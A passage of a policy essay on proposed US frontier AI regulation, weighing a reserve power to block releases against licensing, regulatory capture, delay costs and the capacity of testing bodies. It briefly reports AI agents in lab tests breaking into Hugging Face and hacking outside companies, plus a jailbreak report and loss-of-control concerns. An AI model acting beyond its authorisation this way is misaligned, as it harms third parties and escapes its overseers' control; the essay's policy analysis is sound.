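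Congress could take a middle course by adding one power to the July version of FRONTIER. If a verifier found a serious weakness and the developer had no defensible answer, the Under Secretary could order the developer to fix it without waiting for an emergency. The bill already provides for the verifier's report, the developer's reply and a second opinion, so officials would have a written record to review. The government would then have the deferential review described earlier, but much less power over ordinary releases than a licensing system would give it.

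### How close is any of this to becoming law?

Congress was considering dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). House committees had approved eleven over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House had sent the original FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and the bill had gone no further by September.

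In early December the MONITOR Act was two days old and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. That should help proposals written mainly by Democrats, but President Trump could veto them, and he rejected mandatory licensing in his June order.

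Even if the SAFE AI Act became law as early as January 2027, most of its measures would not begin until July 2028, 18 months later.

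## Why should a public body be able to overrule a developer?

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would each let the government block a model it considers dangerous. The case for giving anyone that power rests on five premises:

1. Much of the harm from a bad risk decision would fall on people who had no say in it.
2. The developer judges its own case, under commercial pressure.
3. Some harm is permanent, so a penalty afterwards comes too late.
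4. Officials who can only receive information may learn of a bad decision and still be unable to stop it.
5. Outsiders can recognise some bad decisions before any harm occurs.

If all five are true, some public body should have the power to act on the bad decisions that outsiders can recognise. The conclusion also assumes that officials would do more good than harm with that power, which critics dispute.

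### Strangers bear the risk

Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. The agents that broke into its systems hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worried that more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if that forecast is wrong, the hacked companies had no part in the decision to run the tests.

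Imposing a risk on strangers isn't wrong in itself, since every driver does it. But drivers don't set their own speed limits.

A developer may have its own reasons to protect strangers, because it could lose customers and staff if it became known for carelessness. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

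This is plausible, though the evidence is Amodei's own account of how his rivals responded. It should work best for practices that recruits can see, and few will ever hear how long a company tested a model it uses only internally. Concern for reputation also did not protect Boeing's passengers, although an aircraft maker has as much to lose from a crash as any company. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and that two crashes killed 346 people. Amodei himself says the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

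### A judge in its own case

A developer deciding whether to release a model has a great deal of money at stake, and courts don't normally let judges decide cases in which they have money at stake. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in eleven months. A company with commitments on that scale needs new products to sell, even if its leaders sincerely worry about safety.

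Some of the best evidence of this pressure comes from people who work under it. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version lists 1,171 signatories. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher count the next day. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

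The employees warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that its abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all slow down, but each does better by going fast whatever the others do.

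The letter asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. It didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or for officials to have the power to overrule a particular company. In a statement that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the effort and said the world may at some point need to pace AI's advance.

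The letter supports the claim about commercial pressure much better than it supports the conclusion that a public body should be able to overrule a developer. The signatories wanted tools to slow the whole industry, and stopping one indefensible release would not do that. Some of them also run companies that would benefit if a rule held back their rivals. Still, senior staff at competing companies rarely say publicly that their own employers can't slow down alone.

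Developers have sometimes held back without being ordered to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed training. Amodei, its CEO, says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead over competitors.

These examples show that developers sometimes resist commercial pressure. But the public needs even the least careful developer to hold back when it should. Suppose five developers each face a similar hard decision and each has a 95% chance of making it responsibly. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.95^5, or about 77%. That leaves about a 23% chance that at least one makes the bad decision, and the others can't stop it.

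### Penalties that come too late

No fine can recall published weights or bring back people killed by a pathogen, so someone has to prevent such harm beforehand.

An economist might reply that penalties also work beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster will spend money to avoid one. This is true up to the point where the disaster costs more than the company is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 5,000. The precaution is worth $200 million to society:

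$1 trillion / 5,000 = $200 million

But if the developer is worth $200 billion, its owners can't lose more than that. To them, the precaution is worth at most $40 million:

$200 billion / 5,000 = $40 million

They come out $60 million ahead by skipping it, even if they know that a court would make the company pay everything it had.

Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap. Bullock (2026) describes a proposal by Gabriel Weil that combines insurance requirements with punitive damages and strict liability for certain harms. An insurer would have its own reason to demand precautions, but its funds are also limited, so the largest disasters would remain partly uncovered.

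Delay can do permanent harm too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Deaths like his are a strong reason not to hold back AI research in general, but a much weaker reason to let a developer skip a few weeks of work on one model's safeguards while customers can still use similar models.

### Knowing without being able to act

California's attorney general could learn everything about the release in the 90% case and still have no power under SB 53 to stop it. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, warns that supervisors without sanctions could become "mere well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure". Testing models before release doesn't solve this problem by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal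 to require developers to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without the results.

Officials without authority may also get worse information. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory and general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI disclose more. The problem is worse for models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls the problem circular, because oversight of these models "requires information that only oversight could compel".

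A power to give orders can make milder measures more effective even if officials rarely use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on research into regulation to argue that a warning has little force when a company knows an order will never follow. Wills similarly argues that companies have an incentive to be open with their supervisors because they can then expect lighter oversight.

Information may still be enough if it leads someone else to act. The Hugging Face break-in prompted a bill in Congress and formal questions from the European Commission. The Commerce Department had gone further in June, when it responded to a report of a jailbreak by using export controls that were not designed for chatbots.

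The June controls count against the argument's fourth premise, because they show that officials who learn of a danger may find a power to act on it in an old law. But Anthropic received no detailed evidence or public standard before it had to take its models offline. Bullock expects officials to keep improvising in a "haphazard, legally suspect, case-by-case" way if Congress passes nothing. If he is right, the practical choice is between a power with published rules and one that officials make up under pressure. Even someone who would prefer officials to have no such power then has a good reason to want the rules written.

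### Recognising a bad decision in advance

After a disaster, the warnings that came before it look obvious. People forget the equally alarming warnings that came to nothing, and investigators who know the outcome may blame a company for a decision that was sensible at the time. This hindsight problem is the most serious objection to letting a public body overrule a developer, because a power to stop bad decisions is useless if nobody can identify them in time.

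Warnings written down before a failure are better evidence, because hindsight can't explain them. Nuclear regulators drafted an order to close Davis-Besse before anyone found the hole in its reactor, and bank examiners recorded weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed. But these two cases don't show how often regulators gave similar warnings about reactors and banks that turned out to be sound.

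A regulator could collect that evidence for AI. Before each release, its reviewers would write down which safeguards they expected to fail and seal these predictions, then compare them with which ones attackers got past over the following year. This would soon show whether the reviewers could spot weak safeguards, but it would reveal little about catastrophes because they are so rare.

Reviewers can also avoid hindsight bias by judging how the developer made its decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask whether it disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics. They warn that judging people by results alone encourages surgeons, for example, to keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients.

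In a hypothetical case, a developer's safety team warns in writing that a new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Nobody answers the warning, and the company publishes the model's weights the next day. An outsider with access to these records could call the decision indefensible before any outbreak, and would be right even if none occurred.

Many real cases will be harder. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Outsiders would probably have done no better than staff with full access. There is also no agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how to define acceptable risk in a way that relates meaningfully to harm.

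Outside officials can therefore recognise bad decisions in advance only when the decisions are fairly extreme and the officials have enough expertise to understand the evidence. The argument for letting them overrule a developer needs only some recognisable cases, so it still holds, but the power it can justify is limited.

### The argument from democratic legitimacy

Even if developers always made good decisions, they would still be choosing how much danger other people must live with, and those people couldn't vote them out. Amodei, who runs an AI company, writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Karpf addresses who should set the pace of frontier AI development and answers in a subtitle, "Not Dario Amodei". Wills argues that supervision would put the public interest "in-the-loop" when a company decides whether to deploy a risky model.

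The public seems to have had little say so far in deciding what risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues gave one developer 0% on consulting the public or regulators about this, because they found no evidence that it had done so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists affected members of the public among those who should help define acceptable risk.

Voters don't elect most regulators either, but regulators work under a law that elected representatives can change, and those representatives can call them in to explain a decision. Officials lose much of this advantage when they act without clear rules. An elected administration imposed the June export controls, yet Bullock thinks a programme "made up on the fly" can never be as democratically legitimate as a well-designed statute.

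National borders are a harder problem, because a national regulator doesn't answer to the people its decisions affect in other countries. If an American regulator approves a model that someone then uses to attack a hospital in Europe, the patients have no vote in American elections, though they may still be safer with an American regulator than with none.

The argument also doesn't establish how much power a legislature should take. After considering its options, California's legislature chose disclosure in 2025, a choice as democratic as licensing would have been. The public has a right to the final say on grounds of legitimacy, and the danger of permanent harm to strangers is a reason to use that right.

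### From a reserve power to licensing

Together, the five premises support a reserve power. The developer would normally decide, and officials could step in when its decision was clearly bad. Licensing goes further, because every model has to wait for approval, including the many that a careful company has tested properly. Someone who wants licensing needs to defend several more claims:

- Bad decisions are common enough, or costly enough, to justify checking every model.
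- Officials can judge borderline decisions as well as extreme ones, and can do so quickly.
- Officials with only a reserve power would often learn of a bad decision too late.
- When the evidence is unclear, the developer should have to wait.

The campaign group ControlAI defends something close to this full position. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning Britain's AI Security Institute into a regulator that would require separate licences to train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, to operate a data centre above a certain size, and to build applications on a licensed model. The regulator would also forbid superintelligent AI, AI that improves other AI, and any system without a robust safety case for the capabilities that cause concern. ControlAI's main reason is the risk of human extinction. If that risk is substantial, it makes sense to put the burden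 of proof on the developer, because even a small chance of stopping a fatal mistake would justify a long delay.

In *Radical Optionality*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should wait for clearer evidence before restricting AI developers. They oppose a licensing system that would let companies develop only systems already proved safe. They accept that a transformative technology with military uses will need some government oversight, but they think governments have a terrible record of predicting how technology will develop, and that strict rules written too early are hard to undo. They want governments to spend heavily now on expert staff, access to information and flexible legal powers.

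A reserve power fits Winter and Bullock's approach fairly well, because officials could prepare to act without slowing most releases. They think such a power carries some risk. In a separate piece, Bullock concedes that libertarians may see it as giving the government a hammer and promising that agencies won't "start hallucinating nails".

Wills's position lies between the two. He proposes a law forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. The company would need permission to be in the business, but officials wouldn't have to approve each model. They could begin by spreading good practice, and later delay a release or revoke a licence if they found a serious risk. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* limits the case for supervision to fields where no other kind of regulation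 would work and where the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets that test.

A country could also move towards licensing in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a path that starts with companies notifying the government before a large training run. Regulators would later require a risk assessment, and eventually might have to approve the run in advance, as they do for rocket launches. Approval of releases could develop similarly, starting with companies sharing their test results. Each stage would give officials experience before they took on a harder job, but licensing introduced this slowly could arrive after the models it was meant to control.

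The best reason to go beyond a simple reserve power is that officials may learn of a decision too late, especially when a developer plans to publish weights. But a waiting period could solve much of this problem. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials act to stop them. A developer could likewise give notice and wait before publishing weights or weakening an important safeguard.

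In the 90% case, officials would use that time to find out how well the rival's safeguards work. If they still didn't know when the period ended, the developer could release its model, whereas under a licensing system it would have to keep waiting.

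## Why might that power do more harm than good?

The case for a reserve power assumes officials would use it well. Critics expect politicians to abuse it, large companies to exploit it, and delays to do more harm than they prevent. Everyone else may also check models less carefully once officials can stop them.

### Favours in exchange for approval

A company has good reason to please an official who can take its product off the market. If a developer had yearly revenue of $20 billion, a 30-day suspension of its main model might cost it $1.6 billion. The company would do better to grant any favour that cost less, and officials might never have to ask for one openly.

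The favour could concern what the model says. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, an article for the free-market James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) imagines officials who first ask for proof that a model won't help anyone build a cyberweapon. Under a later administration, they ask the developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

Loesel's warning is based on China, which began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to generative AI in 2023. Regulators first treated registration as light paperwork, but later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety.

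A one-party state is weak evidence of what American courts and newspapers would tolerate, but American controls have grown too. The analyst Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gives the example of US export controls on AI chips in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The controls began in October 2022 with a narrow range of products for China. Within about two years, the Biden administration had expanded them into a framework for data centres, chips and advanced models worldwide. The Trump administration dropped that framework, then used export law in a new way against Fable and Mythos.

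In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects any agency that approves models to punish companies the administration dislikes. He says the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. Yet he considers the informal pressure of 2026 worse in some ways than an "FDA for AI". A formal agency would have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over a power that nobody had expected officials to use.

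Londoño therefore asks Congress for clear rules that cover only significant risks and put checks on the regulators. He doesn't say whether regulators should be able to block a model. In November he still favoured light regulation, arguing in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. His main complaint is about officials who have no published test and whom nobody can overrule, which is a reason to write a statute.

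Loesel would rather have no new power. The May article recommends that developers keep voluntarily giving their models to CAISI for testing. That proposal was weakened in June, when the Commerce Department forced Fable offline even though government testers had examined it before its launch. Voluntary testing can't protect a company from political pressure if officials have other ways to punish it.

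A good statute would limit the grounds on which officials could act. Anthropic proposed in June that they should be able to block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up those dangers. It also asked for safeguards against political favouritism. Under such limits, an official who wanted to block a chatbot because of its opinions would need a technical justification as a pretext, which a judge could examine.

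But court review may come too late, because under the July text of the FRONTIER Act a developer could wait 40 days for the decision that lets it go to court. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could lose $2.2 billion in sales in that time, so even a company with an excellent case might settle quietly. Congress could reduce this pressure by letting a court review an order within days and by making officials publish any promise a company gives to get its model back on the market. Favouritism towards a company that officials choose to leave alone would be harder to deal with, because there would be no order to challenge.

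### Who writes the rules, and who can afford them?

When Amodei outlined his legislation on 30 November, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks objected to the "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". The outline includes audits and evaluators inside companies, and a company with many small custom models might have to pay for these checks repeatedly.

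Compliance could burden small developers much more than large ones. If it cost $20 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%.

Sacks opposes this kind of regulation more generally. In September he said that safety was up to developers and that the fears were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. But people who want regulation share his suspicion of the AI companies proposing it. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race down, Anthropic was winning it and had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

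A company's self-interest doesn't make its proposal wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at who would have to pay and who helped write the rules. The secret federal review framework does badly on the second question. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish it. Officials had previewed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, who might one day have to follow rules that their largest competitors had already read.

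A high threshold would spare most small companies, but Congress would have to choose what to measure. Sacks objected in October that Anthropic's draft bill, with a threshold starting at 10^25 computing operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

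A fixed computing threshold can also miss dangerous models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could, after four years, match a model trained at California's threshold of 10^26 operations with an eighth of the computing power. So the threshold might cover more and more ordinary companies while missing an efficient developer with a dangerous model.

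Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would measure a company's spending instead. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. A spending threshold would protect start-ups, but it would leave out a small developer whose model was dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and modify.

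Congress could avoid much of this dilemma by exempting smaller developers from the paperwork but not from the power to intervene. The July version of FRONTIER required only very large developers to hire a verifier, but its emergency power covered every company above the computing threshold. An emergency power costs a careful start-up almost nothing until officials use it, so the objection about compliance costs is much stronger against compulsory audits or licensing than against an emergency power.

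Capture can also happen without lobbying or corruption. Ball observes that regulators struggle not to defer to companies that know far more than they do. A regulator that always deferred would leave safety decisions largely with the developers, as they are now. It would do more damage if it accepted the developers' view of which rivals were dangerous.

### What does a delay cost?

People can die while waiting for a useful model. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and says he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Delay could also mean losing ground to China. Ball wrote that "every month matters" in AI development when he warned that a single bad court ruling could set American companies back. A slow regulator could also set them back.

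Neither Ball nor Loesel puts a figure on the loss. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how large the American lead is and which rules would shorten or protect it. The known delays from 2026 are fairly short. The Commerce Department's controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners for 13 days. Anthropic chose a longer delay, putting off training its next model for six weeks.

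Critics of licensing often point to medicine, where Anthropic says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Much of that time goes to trials in patients, so the figure is a poor guide to how long an AI review would take. The comparison is more useful as a warning about what happens when an agency assumes that most new products will fail.

The harm from a review also depends on what the developer can do while it waits. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days, and officials take 30 days to review each one. If the company can work on the next model during the review, every release comes 30 days late, but the company doesn't fall further behind. If it has to wait for approval before starting the next model, each cycle takes 90 days, and a Chinese competitor without such a rule gains 30 days with each model, or 120 days after four.

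Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, which is a delay of the second kind. He accepts the drawbacks because he thinks AI is advancing too fast to control safely. He rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. A power to hold back a release would not slow development in the same way if the developer could keep working.

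A reserve power would also delay far fewer models than licensing. In the earlier invented example, a deferential reviewer blocked about two of every 100 decisions. If each block lasted 60 days, developers would lose about 120 days in total. If a licensing system reviewed 100 models for 30 days each, they would lose 3,000 days, even if every model were approved. Some of those reviews would prevent disasters that a reserve power would miss, so the comparison doesn't show which system is better. But delay is a much weaker objection to a reserve power than to licensing.

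In the 90% case, customers could use the rival's similar model during a few weeks of extra work. If the developer argues that its model adds little danger because the rival's does the same things, it could not easily also argue that the public would suffer badly without it. Suspending a model that hospitals or businesses already depend on would do much more harm, especially if it had no close substitute.

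### When silence looks like approval

Once officials can stop a model, people may assume that any model still on sale is safe. Companies already use official involvement to reassure the public, as Anthropic did with Fable and OpenAI with GPT-5.6. An agency may say nothing about a model because it had no time to review it, but customers can't tell that from its silence.

This could make a partly effective regulator worse than none. Suppose journalists, investors, customers and staff together prevent half of all bad releases, and a new agency would catch 40% by itself. If the two kinds of check are independent, they prevent 70% together:

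1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7

Now suppose everyone else relaxes and catches only 10%. The total falls to 46%, which is lower than before the agency existed:

1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.46

For this to happen, the other checks would have to weaken a great deal, from 50% to below about 17%. Nobody knows whether they would, and watchdog groups might instead use an agency's published reasons to ask better questions.

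Official approval can also protect a company in court. Ball notes that many American states changed their liability laws, in some cases giving companies a defence if a regulator had approved their product. Federal law can go further. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a patient injured by a burst heart catheter could not bring state-law claims over its safety, because the FDA had approved the device before it went on sale. In 1996 the Court had allowed such claims over a pacemaker that went through a lighter process. A developer with an AI licence might ask for similar protection. If it succeeded, victims would lose the ability to bring such claims, which now act as a check on developers.

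Congress can limit this by stating that official silence is not approval and doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits. Share prospectuses already carry a warning that the SEC has not approved the shares and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Under merger law, officials can still sue after the waiting period ends. The same rule would suit a waiting period before a developer publishes model weights, although officials could not recall the weights even if they later won in court.

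More reporting won't necessarily keep officials alert. Reason Foundation warns that California's quarterly summaries, which large developers must file even when nothing has changed, could become a formality that makes the important risks harder to spot.

Developers may also learn less about their own models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a law applies only to models with dangerous properties, companies have a reason not to look for them. A reserve power could have the same effect if officials acted only on dangers that a developer had already found. To prevent this, officials would need to treat a missing test as a fault, so that a company gained nothing by skipping the test.

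### Ball's alternative to a central regulator

According to Wiblin's summary of an interview, Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, but thinks most proposals for governing it are premature and could lock in bad rules. In his 2025 framework, he accepts that society has a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse. He doubts that a single government agency is the right way to do it.

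One of Ball's reasons is that a central regulator would attract lobbying from every group whose business AI threatens, including lawyers, hospitals, schools and media companies. These groups might ask it, for instance, to require a licensed professional to check any AI work that competes with theirs. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. This is a strong argument against a regulator for all of AI, but lawyers' associations would have very little reason to lobby over a law that covered only catastrophic risks.

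Funding is a harder problem. Ball gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. He wrote in 2025 that Congress had underfunded it, despite support from both parties, and that it relied on outdated computer systems. An AI regulator might also get broad duties and a small budget. Ball also doubts that government can adopt new technology quickly, or that companies would trust it with commercial secrets.

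He would instead let a government commission license several competing private bodies. A developer could choose one, meet its safety standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, victims could not sue the developer over a customer's misuse of its model unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer that body had certified.

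In the 90% case, a private body that required 95% could withdraw the developer's certificate. The developer would lose its legal protection but could still release the model, and probably would if it expected sales to bring in more than lawsuits would cost. Ball's scheme therefore makes a bad decision more expensive but doesn't forbid it. The threat of lawsuits would be too weak a deterrent against a disaster that cost more than the company was worth. One possible adjustment he suggests is to limit the full protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

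A court that applied his exception for gross negligence would have to recognise an extreme decision, much like a clearly unreasonable one. But it would do so after the harm, when its judgement could no longer stop the release.

Hadfield and Clark, whose earlier work Ball drew on, describe a compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Governments would require companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, and a developer could not avoid it by giving up a legal benefit. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports Ball's general vision but sees limits when AI becomes transformative or national security takes over. A power to stop a model would matter most in those circumstances.

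Ball also has an interest to declare. SmarterX reported that by the summer of 2026 he was about to join OpenAI, though he stressed that his views were his own. His framework came out more than a year earlier.

His paper with Ramakrishnan instead proposes regulating a company's procedures and activities, not each model. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They write, "There is no such thing as a safe model per se". A model's safety also depends on who can change it, how the company monitors it and whether an employee could sabotage the monitoring. Company-wide rules could cover those matters, as well as models the company never releases.

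Such rules could range from disclosure to the constant oversight that nuclear plants face, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between them. They mention the option of requiring an independent auditor for decisions that are risky by the developer's own standards, or perhaps by those of its peers. If weakening a safeguard counted as such a decision, an auditor would examine the move from 99% to 90% before the release. An official would still need separate authority to stop the release.

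### Which objections apply to a narrow power?

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, asks where a risk attaches and whether a proposed rule targets that point. By that test, delay and compliance costs count mostly against licensing, because it burdens careful developers as well as careless ones. Ball's argument about interest groups counts against a regulator with broad duties, and Londoño's complaints about secret standards and private bargaining count against power that courts cannot check in time.

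Any power to stop a model creates risks of political pressure and false assurance. Short deadlines and published reasons can reduce these risks, but a company will still try to please the officials who hold the power, and some customers will still trust a model because nobody has blocked it. Developers can capture even a small agency if it has to rely on them for technical knowledge.

A critic could reasonably decide that these remaining dangers outweigh the benefit of stopping a few indefensible releases. That would be a strong argument against the power if Congress could also prevent officials from using older laws against models. The July text of FRONTIER would prevent this only for imminent catastrophic risks. If officials keep their other powers, rejecting a narrow statute would leave developers exposed to the kind of pressure Anthropic faced in June.

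## Who could judge a developer's decision competently?

A reserve power requires a reviewer who can tell an indefensible release from one that is only worrying. In the 90% case, the reviewer would have to find out how the developer arrived at that figure and how well the rival's safeguards work.

No existing body has everything it would need to judge a developer's decision competently. The reviewer would need access to the models and the developer's internal records, including any warnings from staff. Its own staff would have to understand the tests well enough to notice a bad one, and would need time to work before the release. The reviewer would also have to be independent of both the developer and politicians who might want a particular answer.

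### Government testers

The American testing centre, CAISI, had changed its name again by October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the American centre's funding at about $15 million because it includes a temporary loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that doing everything the Trump administration has asked of it would take $84 million. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a July hearing that the centre would probably need close to $100 million, according to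 FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

IFP puts the full cost of one technical expert at about $350,000 a year. At that price, $10 million pays for 28 experts and no computing power. Suppose five developers each finish a model every 60 days, and the centre has 30 days to test each one. The centre would be testing two or three models at any time, with about eleven experts on each to cover risks ranging from cyberattacks to pathogens.

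Those people are hard to hire. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that they could easily earn more in private companies, and suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". Temporary posts would keep the centre's skills current, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer afterwards has a reason not to offend it.

The centre can still work quickly, as it did with GPT-5.6. Governments also have resources that private testers don't. The Institute for Security and Technology lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but warns that agencies lack usable arrangements for sharing them with model evaluators. Access to models can also be uneven within one government. According to IFP, the agency that defends American infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

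The American centre, like the British institute, has no legal right to demand a model. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

The American centre's independence is also in doubt. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency now fills in. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently become an informal boss for the centre's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

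The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the administration about reports that it had ordered the centre to stop. If the White House can keep a finding secret, the public can't tell whether officials ignored a warning or never received one. Some people think, however, that working closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

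The centre has a second job that fits badly with judging developers. NIST, its parent agency, lists among the centre's tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An agency that defends an industry against foreign regulation will find it awkward to call one of that industry's main products indefensible at home. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

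Britain's AI Security Institute is in a better position. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it in October. But by its own account it is still a directorate of a government department, so ministers control its money and could do to it what the White House has done to CAISSI.

### Supervisors who stay

A testing team sees a model for a few weeks, but the supervisors Wills proposes would follow the company all year, as bank examiners do. They could read internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data whenever something looked odd. They would also learn about models that the developer uses only internally, which a reviewer who waits for a release would miss.

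They could delay a release, revoke a licence or require changes to a model. Wills proposes that they begin by giving advice, partly because many of the most serious risks are still speculative.

*The Frontier Scenario*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a fictional developer, Unicorn AI, with a resident team of 10 to 12 examiners. The developer doesn't need the examiners' approval for its research or product decisions. But because they are there every day, they would notice if an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks took only two.

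Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally. A separate team of government specialists then has 30 days to test the model without its safeguards, using tests Unicorn has never seen. If they find nothing, Unicorn can go ahead. In the story, they find that the model is better at cyberattacks than Unicorn's own tests had shown and has crossed a danger threshold. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan, and internal use stops while Unicorn carries out the plan.

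The story assumes that the government has excellent testers and that the company cooperates. The legal solution is also easy, because Unicorn's own framework requires stronger safeguards above the threshold. The developer in the 90% case has already amended its framework, so examiners would need a government standard or the power to declare the amendment indefensible.

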